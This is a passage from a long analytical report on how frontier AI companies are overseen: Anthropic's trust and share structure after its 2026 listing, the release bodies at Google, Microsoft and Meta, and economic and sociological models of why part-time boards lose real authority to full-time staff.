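Cuéllar went from helping to choose the directors Anthropic's chief executive answers to, to working for that chief executive. Nothing public suggests that the prospect of a job affected anything he did as a trustee, and he was an obvious candidate if Anthropic wanted a senior lawyer who already understood its mission. But other trustees can now see such a job as a possible next step. The rule against financial stakes covers what trustees own while they serve, but a future salary can influence people just as much. A cooling-off rule, which makes an overseer wait before taking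 a job at the company, would address this, but Anthropic does not seem to have published one for trustees.

When he moved, Cuéllar also took with him his knowledge of what worried the trustees and how they discussed it. The management they oversee can now draw on that knowledge, and the trust had to start again with someone new.

### What changed with the stock listing

On October 26, 2026, Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public, and trading began on November 19. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, expected the listing to put growing pressure on the company's unusual governance. According to Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*, the company expected to keep about $117 billion from the sale, and several of its suppliers bought shares alongside the public.

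Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes five classes of stock. The public buys Class A shares, with one vote each, while business partners mostly hold Class N shares, which have almost no votes. Employees other than the founders get Class E shares, which vote only on a few matters. The trust holds the only Class T share. The seven co-founders jointly own the only Class F share, which has no economic value but carries 50.1% of the vote on matters that go to stockholders generally. Those matters include electing every director the trust does not choose.

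The founders keep this majority however many new shares the company sells. According to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, if most of the founders can't agree on a vote, their votes are split in the same proportions as those of Class A holders. The founders' share disappears once their group has had fewer than three members for 90 days. The trust's share doesn't expire, so the trust should eventually become the strongest voter. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report, the board will then divide into three groups with staggered three-year terms, which makes a quick takeover harder.

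The trust elects four of the seven directors and the founders elect three, but the trust lacked its majority for much of 2026. Jay Kreps, whom the trust had elected, resigned in May, and his seat was still empty in late October. The trust's remaining directors were Reed Hastings, the co-founder of Netflix; Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis; and Chris Liddell, a former finance chief of Microsoft. The other three were Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive; Daniela Amodei, its president; and the investor Yasmin Razavi. If the board split three to three, the company's charter at that time gave the chief executive the deciding vote, as loops points out. The trustees could have restored their majority at any time by filling the empty seat.

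Even with every seat full, the trustees can freely choose only three of the seven directors, one short of a majority. The fourth seat they fill is a "designated" seat. If the trust picks a director for it, or removes that director without alleging misconduct, the board's nominating committee can refuse and send the question to a vote of the employees, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese summary of a TechCrunch report.

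Nasdaq normally requires independent directors to run the nominating committee, but it exempts companies that a single holder controls. Anthropic qualifies because the trust elects most of the board. KSL reports that Anthropic used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei on the committee. The trust's power over the board therefore let a co-founder and executive join the committee that can challenge the trust's choice. The effect may be small, because the committee can only refer the choice to employees, who might well side with the trustees.

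In 2023, OpenAI's employees decided who would lead the company by threatening to leave. Anthropic's employees get a formal vote, but on a narrower question. There is good reason to ask them because they know the company better than any trustee, though many presumably own shares and would consider the share price when voting.

The board also has a safety and risk committee of two members, Narasimhan and Liddell. Neither is an AI researcher, and Narasimhan has one of the most demanding full-time jobs in the drug industry, though that job involves deciding when a product has been tested enough. The trust elected both of them, so the committee is at least independent of the founders' votes. It helps oversee the safety and security of models, but there seems to be no public evidence that it can block a release by itself, as OpenAI's committee can.

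### Can stockholders overrule the trust?

Changing the trust's powers normally requires the consent of the trustees and of either the directors or the stockholders. But Anthropic designed the trust so that a large enough supermajority of stockholders can change those powers without the trustees' consent, and the size of that supermajority rises over time. Anthropic called this override a "failsafe" for an untested structure.

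*Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argued that stockholders might be able to overrule or abolish the trust, and that outsiders couldn't tell how easy that would be.

Anthropic kept its trust agreement private for three years, though the rules in it would have settled who holds control. On October 22, 2026, Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, still criticized the undisclosed terms. Anthropic published the agreement four days later with its stock filing.

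Neither Anthropic's 2023 announcement nor the designers' article gives a number for the supermajority. If the failsafe counts votes the way an ordinary shareholder resolution does, outside investors can't use it alone, because together they have only 49.9%. The founders would need about a third of the outside investors' votes to reach a two-thirds threshold, and about 70% of them to reach an 85% threshold. But the failsafe may leave the founders' special share out of the total, as the agreement does when it sets out who may sue to enforce the trust. In that case, the share wouldn't help the founders reach the threshold. Mowshowitz, who went through the whole filing, concluded that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

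A trust's strength also depends on who can take a breach of it to court. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, reports that outside shareholders can sue only if they have held at least 10% of the relevant voting shares for a year and keep them throughout the lawsuit. At the offer price of $83, a tenth of all Anthropic's shares would cost roughly $140 billion. Excluding the non-voting shares, the stake would still cost tens of billions. The trustees, the company and the founders' group can enforce the agreement without meeting that test. None of them is a public official, whereas California's attorney general can take OpenAI to court over its commitments.

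Some critics have the opposite worry. Fortune (2026) quoted Fried, who objects to entrusting a company's mission to people its owners can't easily remove. Fried's example was the independent board of Ben & Jerry's, the ice cream maker, whose members "could do whatever they wanted" however much they cost the parent company, Unilever. Anthropic's answer is the failsafe. The designers argue that a trust needs some check on its own members, particularly when nobody has tried the arrangement before. Satisfying both sets of critics is hard because any power that lets stockholders remove a reckless trustee also lets them remove a cautious one. A very high threshold is probably the best compromise, so the exact percentage matters.

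*As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) quotes the law scholar Kevin Frazier, who called the choice of five trustees "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals." Frazier added that the founders' role in choosing the first trustees could help preserve the mission or cast doubt on the trustees' independence.

### What help the trustees have

There seems to be no public record of the trust employing staff, having its own budget or retaining advisers. It has an administrative trustee, a Delaware institution, but that post exists to keep the trust under Delaware law.

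The trustees can ask the company for help instead. Morley and colleagues describe an agreement that lets the trustees request any information or resources reasonably appropriate to the trust's purpose. The company may refuse, for instance, to protect customers' secrets or because the expense is clearly unreasonable and far exceeds the benefit. That wording favours the trustees, since a company with more than $100 billion in the bank would find it hard to refuse a request for two analysts to check a risk report. But like OpenAI's committee, the trustees would rely on the company they oversee for that help.

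The trust has some chance to speak in public. Anthropic plans to publish a *Public Benefit Report* every year, and the 2026 report closes with a commentary from the trust. The commentary is at most two pages long and appears in a document that the company produces.

### Who decides whether a model is safe enough

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy gives most safety decisions to employees. Staff write the risk report. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee who oversees the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether plans to develop or release the model can go ahead. Sharma describes their decision as final under the policy.

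The board and the trust have to approve a report only if it relies heavily on marginal risk, the comparison with other developers' models. Involving outsiders makes sense in these cases because a company under pressure from competitors will be strongly tempted to use that comparison. But the employees who write the report are the first to judge how heavily it relies on marginal risk. They could present the same facts as proof that the safeguards are good enough, and the report would then not need the trust's approval. If the trustees suspect that this has happened, the trust can request an outside review, which is a partial remedy.

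The stock filing explicitly denies the trustees authority over daily management or strategy, according to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026). Frazier told Stokel-Walker that he had not seen any explicit requirement for management to defer to the board on whether to release a dangerous model. Two employees make that decision unless the directors step in. The directors could still overrule or dismiss the chief executive, as the directors of any company can.

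### The training delay of November 2026

On November 30, 2026, eleven days after the listing, Dario Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had delayed the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks, until January. The company wanted the time to improve security and alignment, and Amodei said no incident had prompted the decision. Anthropic also stopped general releases of new frontier models until it had better filters against misuse.

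The chief executive announced the delay. There seems to be no public record that the board or the trust requested it, voted on it or heard about it in advance, though they may have done all three. The scaling policy, as Sharma describes it, requires their approval for certain decisions to go ahead but not for a decision to wait, so management could have made this decision alone without breaking any rule.

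The delay is evidence against the simplest worry about the listing, that public shareholders would make caution impossible. It also went further than some readers of the filing had expected. In October, Mowshowitz had understood Anthropic to mean that it would accept outside assessors inside the company but would slow down only if the rest of the industry did too. The founders' voting majority may have helped, because shareholders who disliked the delay could not outvote them.

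The six-week delay also cost fairly little. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Sharma suggests that boards ask what a 90-day pause would cost before they approve a launch, and this delay was less than half as long. Mowshowitz put Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion, so a long pause could be very expensive.

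The episode is weak evidence about the trust either way, because Amodei wanted to wait and the trustees and their directors had nobody to overrule. They would face a harder test if they wanted a delay and Amodei wanted to go ahead, but no such dispute has become public.

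## What have Google, Microsoft, Meta and others used instead?

OpenAI and Anthropic gave outsiders some legal power, whereas Google and Microsoft let their own executives make decisions about releasing AI models. Google also tried a panel of outside experts, as did Axon, which makes Tasers and body cameras for the police. Meta still pays for an outside board with its own staff. The board can make binding decisions, but only about what people may post.

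### Google's nine-day council

Google announced its Advanced Technology External Advisory Council on March 26, 2019, and ended it on April 4. According to Google's *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI* (2019), the council would complement the internal processes behind the company's AI Principles, an ethical charter from the year before. Its eight members could advise on questions such as face recognition and biased algorithms but could not block anything.

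The members would have had little time for this work. Piper (2019), in *Google cancels AI ethics board in response to outcry*, reported that Google planned four meetings that year. Joanna Bryson, a computer scientist on the council, expected to spend the first one testing a draft policy on face recognition. Bryson (2019) wrote in *What We Lost When We Lost Google ATEAC* that this one day was at least a quarter of the time Google wanted from each member. Four days is about 32 hours a year, while OpenAI's tax return lists about 260 hours a year for its outside directors. It is unclear whether Google meant to pay the members, and the council ended before it needed a staff or a budget.

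Within a week, one invitee had declined and Google employees were petitioning against another, Kay Coles James, according to Bloomberg's *Google Scraps New AI Ethics Council After Outcry*. James was president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, and the employees opposed her views on transgender people and immigration. Google concluded that the council could not work as intended and promised to find other ways to get outside opinions.

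Full-time staff thus ended a part-time panel by openly protesting its choice of members, not by knowing more about the technology. Google might have avoided the protest by consulting staff first, so the episode is weak evidence about whether four days a year would have been enough.

### Axon's ethics board

Axon's AI ethics board lasted for years and sometimes changed what the company did. It had 12 members according to Fortune (2022), or 13 according to Government Fleet's *Axon Pauses Development of Active Shooter Response Drone* (2022). They were experts on technology, policing and privacy who had other jobs. One was a lawyer at the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, who served in a personal capacity, as EFF (2022) disclosed. There seems to be no readily available figure for their pay and no sign that they controlled their own budget.

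The board could only advise. Its former chair, the law professor Barry Friedman, told The Markup (2023) that its operating principles required Axon to consult the board before announcing a plan like the one that ended it. Members who resigned said in the Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022) that they had influenced some of the company's decisions. In 2019, for instance, Axon took the board's advice and kept face recognition off its body cameras.

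In spring 2022 the members considered a small trial of drones armed with Tasers and voted 8 to 4 against it, AI News reported. A few weeks later, after mass shootings in Buffalo and Uvalde, Axon chief executive Rick Smith announced a much bigger plan to place armed drones in schools and other likely targets and surround those places with cameras streaming live video. Friedman had begged Smith not to announce it without consulting the board.

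Nine members resigned on June 6. By then Axon had said it was pausing the project, according to AP's *Axon halts plans for Taser drone as 9 on ethics board resign*. The resignations and the protest around them got the project paused, which the members' vote had not done, although Axon also faced public anger and might have backed down anyway. But members can use resignation as pressure only once. The Markup reported that Axon later bought a maker of military drones, and by then most of the people who had objected in 2022 were gone.

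The duty to consult gave the board less protection than it seemed to, because the members had no way to enforce it and Smith could quickly break it. If the power to make the announcement had been reserved to the board, the 8 to 4 vote would probably have decided whether it went ahead.

### Meta's Oversight Board

Meta's Oversight Board decides whether particular posts should stay on Facebook, Instagram and Threads. It does not decide whether Meta may release an AI model. But it has its own full-time staff and money set aside to pay them, and the safety boards at OpenAI and Anthropic appear to have neither.

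A user who has lost an appeal inside Meta can take the case to the board, and Meta can also refer hard cases. The board receives far more appeals than it can hear, so its staff shortlist cases using criteria set by a committee of members, and the committee chooses from that list. A panel of five members decides each case. Staff help with research and drafting, and a majority of the full board must approve the text. Meta must follow the ruling on the post in question unless doing so would break the law. The board can also recommend policy changes, which Meta must answer but need not adopt.

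Meta adopted about 75% of the more than 300 recommendations its Oversight Board made between 2020 and 2025, according to MediaPost's *Meta To Continue Funding Oversight Board Through 2028*. That is a respectable record for advice, though a small wording change counts the same as an expensive policy change in that percentage. Members who want to be heard may also avoid proposing what they expect Meta to refuse.

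PCMag reported that the board had 22 members in 2024. The law professor Kate Klonick wrote in the New Yorker in 2021 that members earned six-figure salaries for about 15 hours' work a week. At that rate, 22 members work 330 hours a week, or about eight full-time jobs. There seems to be no current public figure for the number of staff, so the ratio of staff to members can't be calculated. The staff answer to the board, not to Meta's managers. They also decide which appeals the members see, so control could shift from the members to their own employees.

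Meta funds its Oversight Board through an irrevocable trust, so it can't take back money it has already put in. In 2024 it promised at least $30 million a year for three years, according to Reuters' *Meta commits extra funding to oversight board until 2028* (2026). Yet in April 2024 the board told some employees that their jobs were at risk, according to GigaLaw's *Meta Plans to Reduce Number of Staff Working on Oversight Board*. PCMag reported that the cuts would probably fall on research support staff. A board representative described the cuts as part of the board's natural evolution.

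Platformer's *Meta has discussed ending funding to the Oversight Board* cites sources who said that Meta had cut the board's funding significantly in 2026, had signalled further cuts in 2027 and 2028, and might stop paying after that. Staff were expecting another round of layoffs. In May 2026 the board's co-chair, Paolo Carozza, announced in *Meta Reaffirms Commitment To Oversight Board With Additional Funding* that new money would keep the board running through 2028. The board did not disclose the amount, but MediaPost put it at $13 million, less than half of what Meta had promised for a single year in 2024.

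Nobody seems to have shown that the cuts changed a ruling, but they did put at risk the staff who give part-time members the time and research they need to disagree with Meta. An irrevocable trust stops a company from taking money back to punish its overseers for past decisions, but the company can still choose not to refill the trust when its money runs out. The trust would have needed about $750 million to pay out $30 million a year indefinitely, at 4% of its value a year.

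A safety board couldn't simply copy this arrangement. Five members can read a disputed post in a minute and take weeks to think about it, but a model takes months to test. A company will also accept binding rulings more readily when each one costs it little. If Meta loses, it restores or deletes a post, while blocking a model may cost its developer a great deal of money.

### Who approves a release at Google and Microsoft

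Google has several overlapping bodies that deal with AI safety, and Microsoft has fewer. The table gives the posts that Google DeepMind, Google's main AI laboratory, listed in spring 2026 and those that Microsoft described in 2024 and 2025.

| Body | Members | Role in a release |
|---|---|---|
| Launch Review forum, Google DeepMind | Not named | Approves the release of models |
| Responsibility and Safety Council, Google DeepMind | Co-chairs: Lila Ibrahim, chief operating officer, and Helen King, vice president for responsibility | Reviews projects against the AI Principles and advises teams |
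| AGI Safety Council, Google DeepMind | Led by Shane Legg, co-founder and chief AGI scientist | Works on extreme risks from future systems; no stated power to block |
| AGI Futures Council, Google | Senior Google managers and directors of its parent company, Alphabet | Advises on long-term risks and opportunities |
| Responsible AI Council, Microsoft | Led by Brad Smith, president, and Kevin Scott, chief technology officer | Discusses policy and progress across the company |
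| Executive officers for AI governance, Microsoft | Not named; they may delegate | Make the final decision on high-risk models |

Google DeepMind's *Responsibility & Safety* page describes its two safety councils, and Google's *Progress Report* (2026) describes the Launch Review forum and the AGI Futures Council. The AGI Futures Council comes closest to a safety board because some of its members are Alphabet directors. But it makes recommendations about the long term, and the Launch Review forum, which approves releases, belongs to the laboratory that built the model.

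Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), the company's policy on severe risks, sets out what happens before that approval. It defines thresholds for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone build a biological weapon. When a model reaches one, staff add safeguards and assess the risk that remains. For the higher thresholds, they also write a safety case, a structured argument that the model is safe enough. The company may release the model only after "the appropriate governance function" accepts the remaining risk. This is presumably the Launch Review forum, but the framework's one short paragraph on governance doesn't name it. The blogger frontierrisk, in *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, called that section "thin" and noted how little the company answers to outsiders.

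Two of the framework's rules give Google's staff more leeway than staff have at OpenAI and Anthropic. A model that reaches no threshold automatically counts as an acceptable risk, whereas OpenAI's SSC can halt such a model. Google's staff may also consider what other developers' public models can already do. At Anthropic, a risk report that relies heavily on this comparison needs approval from the board and the LTBT, but at Google it goes to the same internal body as everything else.

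Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in February 2025, is clearer about who decides. Staff rate a model's dangerous abilities from low to critical. If a model rates high or critical, they must make a written case that they have reduced the risk and that the benefits outweigh the remaining risk. The executive officers responsible for AI governance, "or their delegates", then approve or reject the release. Allowing delegates could matter a good deal, because an officer too busy to read the case may hand the decision to someone closer to the team that wrote it.

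### Google moves its risk assessors

In 2024 Google moved its responsible AI teams from its research division into DeepMind "to be closer to where the models are built and scaled", according to Google's *Building for our AI future*. In August 2026, DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* reported that a similar group, the roughly 90 people on DeepMind's AI responsibility team, would leave DeepMind for Global Affairs, Google's lobbying and public policy division. The team tests whether models could help someone make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, and studies how chatbots affect users psychologically, according to Darth Sahara's Russian report *Google выводит команду по оценке рисков ИИ из DeepMind* (2026).

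Some members of the team feared losing their independence and their access to the people who build the models. King, who runs the team, said its headcount, computing power and access to DeepMind would stay the same. Google said bringing its safety and responsibility teams together would give them more influence.

The risk assessors no longer report to the people whose work they assess, which usually makes assessors more independent, but their new division's job is to persuade governments that Google's products are safe, so it has its own reasons to prefer reassuring results. It is also unclear whether King still co-chairs the Responsibility and Safety Council after the move. DeepMind's leadership was changing at the same time. Demis Hassabis had stepped down as chief executive to become chairman, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026).

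### The board that Microsoft and OpenAI shared

Microsoft and OpenAI once tried to have their executives check one another. Representatives of both companies sat on a Deployment Safety Board, which had to approve the release of their most capable models. Such representatives know the technology well and don't work for the other company's chief executive. But Microsoft had invested billions in OpenAI and was building products on its models, so both companies stood to gain from an early release.

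In late 2022 Microsoft tested a new version of its Bing search engine on users in India. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told the New York Times in June 2024 that the test had used GPT-4, then unreleased, without the joint board's approval. Microsoft first denied this, then confirmed that a small test had included an early version of the model and that the board had not reviewed it beforehand.

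OpenAI's outside directors heard about the test by accident. The journalist Keach Hagey writes in *The Optimist* (2025) that an employee told one of them about it in a corridor after a six-hour board meeting at which Sam Altman had not mentioned the test. Hagey also writes that, in the same period, Altman told the directors that the joint board had approved three new features of GPT-4, but when Helen Toner asked for the paperwork, she found approval for only one. The joint board's members had the knowledge to judge a model, but they couldn't use it when nobody brought the model to them. There seems to be no public record of whether the joint board still meets.

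### What executives know and what they risk

An executive who works on AI full-time will often recognize an odd test result and can ask the tester about it the same afternoon. Someone like Legg, who has worked on AGI for two decades, needs no briefing on what a threshold means. Executives can also decide quickly. For example, a council of managers could have met the same evening to decide whether OpenAI should restart its hacking tests in July 2026.

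But the same executives are responsible for the company's success. Axios described Google as struggling to keep pace with OpenAI and Anthropic when it changed DeepMind's leadership, and a manager who delays a model at such a time puts the company further behind. The chief executive sets that manager's pay and can replace them. Executives who approved a model's design and budget would also have to admit their own mistake to stop it.

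Outsiders find it easier to object because they have less to lose. The nine people who left Axon's board gave up a part-time role and kept their jobs. An executive who resigns over a release gives up a salary and probably unvested shares, and can't take part in the company's decision on the next model.

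## Why does control tend to pass from part-time overseers to full-time staff?

Outsiders may be freer than executives to object to a release, but they need time to find reasons to object. Suppose a board has four members who each work 20 hours a month, or 960 hours a year in total. They oversee a safety team of 20 people who each work 1,800 hours a year, or 36,000 hours in total, which is 37.5 hours for each hour the board works. If the team grows to 100 people, it works 180,000 hours a year, or 187.5 for each board hour, with no change to the rules or the board's hours.

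Checking work is much quicker than doing it, so this ratio alone doesn't show that the board has lost control. Suppose checking takes 2% of the time the work took. Checking the output of 20 people then takes 720 hours, which leaves the board 240 hours to spare. Checking the output of 100 people takes 3,600 hours, so the board can check only a little over a quarter of it. To check everything, each member would have to work half-time on the board.

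The 2% is a guess, and much of a team's work wouldn't need the board's attention anyway. But the board members have to decide which quarter to look at, and the staff are best placed to advise them.

### Experts and amateurs

The German sociologist Max Weber, in his early twentieth-century study *Bureaucracy*, described a political master dealing with trained officials as "a dilettante facing the expert". He thought this was true whether the master was a voting public, a parliament, a king or a small council that chose its own members. Anthropic's trustees, who choose their own successors, resemble that council. A master's right to give orders doesn't make up for knowing less than the officials. When Frederick the Great of Prussia issued decrees to abolish serfdom, his officials ignored them as an amateur's passing ideas.

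Officials owe only part of their advantage to training. They also handle the same business every day, specialise in part of it and know the files. Weber compared them with "notables", people of standing who ran public affairs as an unpaid, part-time honour. Notables worked more slowly and less precisely, and on complicated tasks their delays could make them cost more than salaried officials. They could govern only while the business was simple enough to handle part-time. An organisation therefore has a good reason to hire full-time staff even when none of them wants power.

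Weber also thought that officials increased their advantage by keeping what they knew to themselves. Some secrecy is necessary, for instance in diplomacy, and an AI developer has good reason not to circulate instructions for misusing its models. But Weber argued that officials kept far more secret than their work required, and resisted parliament's attempts to investigate independently because a poorly informed parliament was weak.

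Yet Weber thought experts could be indispensable and still lack power. In a 1906 letter to Robert Michels, a younger sociologist who put more faith in workers' indispensability as a source of power, he pointed out that slaves had been indispensable to economies in which they had no power. Rulers also found ways to use experts without giving in to them. Some set up councils in which several specialists submitted written opinions, so that each kept the others in check. A constitutional king could often influence officials more than an absolute monarch could, because he learned things from public criticism that the officials hadn't told him. In Persia, telegraph officials had orders to report events in the provinces directly to the shah, bypassing the local authorities.

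In each of these cases, the ruler had a source of information besides the officials in charge. Weber took his examples from many centuries and didn't count the cases for and against, so they are more useful for explaining how officials gain control than for showing how often it happens. They do suggest that a board with little time but two independent sources of information may be in a stronger position than one with more time and a single source.

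### From trusted workmate to salaried official

*Oligarchy*, an extract from Robert Michels's book *Political Parties*, describes how members lost control of European socialist parties and trade unions before the First World War. They had tried hard to keep it. In the early Italian farm workers' movement, a representative needed written authority signed by every member before negotiating with employers. The leagues also opened their accounts to all members, partly so that anyone could learn enough bookkeeping to take over the leadership.

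In the early German party, the local representative, or *Vertrauensmann* ("trusted man"), kept his ordinary job and received little or no pay for party work. As the organisations grew and the work became harder, they hired salaried officials and later began to train them. Of the 141 students who attended the Berlin party school in 1910–11, 52 already worked for the labour movement and another 49 found jobs in it as soon as the course finished. The other 40 went back to manual work. Michels thought such schools unintentionally widened the gap between leaders and members.

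The rules hardly changed, and the official was still formally an employee who carried out the members' instructions, but Michels wrote that the members' control became "purely fictitious" as the organisation grew. Members had to rely on summary reports and an occasional committee of inquiry. They couldn't easily replace their leaders, because they had their own jobs to do and didn't know how the office worked. Salaried staff may also come to value a procedure above its purpose, a common complaint about IRBs, but control can pass to them even if they don't.

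Officials who are hard to replace can also threaten to leave. In May 1906, 24 of the 27 socialist deputies in the Italian parliament resigned their seats after disagreeing with party members about a general strike. Voters re-elected all but three. OpenAI's employees made a similar threat in 2023, though to bring back their chief executive rather than to win a vote on policy.

Michels's point about replacement applies to safety boards. A director who doubts the head of a safety team can't do that job in their spare time, and probably doesn't know who else could. Much of his argument doesn't fit a board, because he was writing about thousands of members who could not all meet in one room and who admired good speakers, whereas four directors can meet whenever they like. He also presented as a law what his examples support only as a tendency. Jacobin's *Robert Michels Was a Flawed Theorist of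 Political Oligarchy* (2024) criticises his theory but still accepts that full-time functionaries tend to take over large parties.

### Setting the agenda and choosing the overseers

Staff can also shape a decision by choosing what the board votes on. Michels described members of parliament who used parliamentary techniques in party meetings. They proposed motions at the right moment, worded questions ambiguously and obscured simple matters with technical detail, sometimes in good faith.

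Staff can steer a board's decision without lying, by choosing which options to present. Suppose a company could release a model now, release it in three weeks with an extra safeguard, or hold it for six months. The board would like the three-week delay best and the six-month hold least. The staff want to release now, so they ask the board to choose between that and the six-month hold. The board votes for immediate release. Every figure in its papers may be accurate, and the minutes will show a free choice between two options, but the staff never offered the board the option it would have preferred.

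Managers may also influence who oversees them. Gardiner Means studied how this happened in large companies in *The Separation of Ownership and Control in American Industry* (1931). Stockholders had the legal right to elect directors, but the largest stockholder in the Pennsylvania Railroad owned only 0.34% of the shares, and the 20 largest together owned 2.7%. Since one vote made almost no difference, a typical stockholder either didn't vote or signed a proxy, a form that handed the vote to a committee. The existing managers chose the committee, so they could in effect choose the next directors.

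Means estimated that managers controlled 44% of the 200 largest American companies, and that these manager-controlled companies held 58% of the group's wealth. He admitted that many of his classifications were careful guesses, some based on newspaper reports. Still, manager control became so closely associated with Berle and Means that people began to call the large American public company "the Berle-Means corporation" (Cheffins, 2018, *The Rise and Fall (?) of the Berle-Means Corporation*).

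Owners could sometimes take control back. John D. Rockefeller Jr., who held 14.5% of Standard Oil of Indiana, wanted to remove its chairman, Colonel Stewart. Stewart refused to resign and denied Rockefeller the use of the company's proxy system. Rockefeller wrote to the stockholders at his own considerable expense, hired leading lawyers and won the 1929 election with 65% of the votes cast. The owners' formal authority still mattered, but it took a very rich man with a famous name to use it, while managers in such a fight could charge their costs to the company.

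The danger is milder for a safety board, because its members aren't scattered as those stockholders were, and managers at OpenAI and Anthropic do not appoint their overseers outright. But overseers who work only a few hours a month may rely on executives to suggest new members, and Anthropic's trustees have to consult the chief executive before they choose one.

### A model of formal and real authority

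In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997), the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole turned Weber's idea into a mathematical model. A principal has the right to decide, and an agent looks for projects to propose. One of their examples is a board of directors and its management, so the principal can be called the board and the agent the staff.

In a simple version of the model, several projects look alike until somebody investigates them. One project is best for the board, which values it at 1, and one is best for the staff. These are the same project with probability α; otherwise the staff's favourite is worth nothing to the board. Some of the remaining projects are so bad that nobody would choose a project at random. The board has probability E of learning what every project is worth, and the staff have probability e.

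If the board has learned the options, it picks its own favourite and gets 1. If only the staff have learned them, which happens with probability (1 − E)e, they recommend their favourite. The board then ratifies the proposal, which is sensible here because the proposal is worth α on average and rejecting it is worth nothing. If neither side has learned the options, no project goes ahead.

Learning takes effort, which costs the board E²/2, so that each further gain in certainty costs more than the last. The board's payoff is therefore:

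E + (1 − E)αe − E²/2

The board gets 1 when it learns the options itself, and αe on average from the staff when it doesn't. A small increase in E therefore brings a gain of 1 − αe per unit, while the added burden of study is E per unit. The board should stop where the two are equal, at E = 1 − αe. It studies less when the staff know more or when their wishes are closer to its own.

Suppose the board and the staff want the same project 80% of the time, so α is 0.8. If the staff are few or inexperienced and e is 0.2, αe is 0.16 and the board chooses E = 0.84. If the staff improve until e is 0.9, αe rises to 0.72 and E falls to 0.28.

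| Outcome when α = 0.8 | Staff know little (e = 0.2) | Staff know a lot (e = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|
| Board learns the options and decides | 84% | 28% |
| Staff decide in practice | 3% | 65% |
| No project goes ahead | 13% | 7% |
| Board gets the project it would have chosen | 87% | 80% |
| Cost of the board's effort | 0.35 | 0.04 |
| Board's payoff | 0.51 | 0.76 |

The staff's share of decisions, (1 − E)e, rises from 0.16 × 0.2, or about 0.03, in the first case to 0.72 × 0.9, or about 0.65, in the second. The board gives up most of its real authority, but its payoff rises from 0.84 + (0.16 × 0.16) − 0.35, or 0.51, to 0.28 + (0.72 × 0.72) − 0.04, or 0.76.

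The board's whole gain comes from the effort it saves, because it gets its preferred project 80% of the time, down from 87%. The people whom a dangerous model might hurt don't benefit from that saved effort, so if the board wants what they want, they are worse off after the staff improve. The chance that the board gets its preferred project is 1 − αe + (αe)², which returns to 87% only when αe reaches 0.84. With e at 0.9, the staff would have to want the same project as the board about 93% of the time.

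#### What the staff do in response

These figures hold the staff's effort fixed. In the full model, staff work harder when the board interferes less, because they are more likely to get their way. When a board is too busy to interfere much, staff therefore become more active, which gives the board a reason to do still less. Aghion and Tirole count the extra initiative as a benefit, and argue that a company may benefit from giving managers more people than they can properly supervise.

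This argument concerns the search for good projects, as distinct from monitoring, where everyone knows in advance what misconduct would be, such as embezzlement, and closer checking makes people behave better. A safety board does some of each. If it second-guesses every proposal, the team may stop inventing new safeguards, but close checking should also discourage anyone from leaving a bad test result out of a report.

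The model also gives a reason for the secrecy that Weber described. If the board learns the options, staff get their favourite only when the board shares it, which is 80% of the time in the example. If the board stays ignorant, staff get their favourite whenever they have learned the options themselves, which happens with probability e. Helping the board to learn therefore benefits staff with an e of 0.2 but hurts staff with an e of 0.9. Skilled staff may still be open with a board, out of honesty or because the rules require it, but in this model openness no longer helps them get their favourite.

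Several overseers may together learn less than one would alone. If four board members each do their own reading but receive only a quarter of the benefit when the board gets its way, each is tempted to leave the reading to the others. Under Aghion and Tirole's formula for several equal principals, the chance that at least one of the four learns the options falls from 28% to 21%. Members who care about the outcome for its own sake would have less reason to leave the reading to others.

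Deadlines weaken the board further. The less time there is before a project loses its value, the less the board gains by investigating, and a board that trusts its staff enough may do best not to check at all. Aghion and Tirole remark that directors who wait for the documents before getting involved usually have to approve the annual report. Staff with a proposal the board would dislike may gain by bringing it late. The board should therefore look hardest at proposals that arrive just before a deadline, even though it has the least time to read them.

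A board can sometimes give this sort of approval without losing control. It may know enough to object to a minor decision but choose not to, in order to build a reputation for overruling staff only on important matters. That reputation leaves staff free to take the initiative on the rest.

### When a wrong approval does harm

In the model so far, if the board approves a project without reviewing it, the worst outcome is that the project is worth nothing to the board. Aghion and Tirole acknowledge in a footnote that automatic approval depends on this assumption, which is a poor one for an AI model that might help someone make a biological weapon.

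An extension that is not in their paper accounts for the harm a bad proposal can do. Suppose the staff's proposal suits the board with probability α and then brings a benefit B, but otherwise does harm L. Approving it unread is worth αB − (1 − α)L on average. If refusing brings neither benefit nor harm, the board should approve only when this value is above zero, so α must exceed L/(B + L). This threshold is 50% when the harm is as large as the benefit, 83% when it is five times as large, and 99% when it is 99 times as large.

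At an α of 80%, the board in the earlier example was right to approve proposals unread. But if the harm is five times the benefit, each unread approval loses 0.2 on average, and the board should refuse. It also has a strong reason to study the options itself again, because it gains nothing from the staff's knowledge when it rejects every proposal it hasn't understood. With the same cost of effort, its best choice would be E = 1, or learning everything. Four people with 960 hours a year can't do that, so they would have to reject many proposals.

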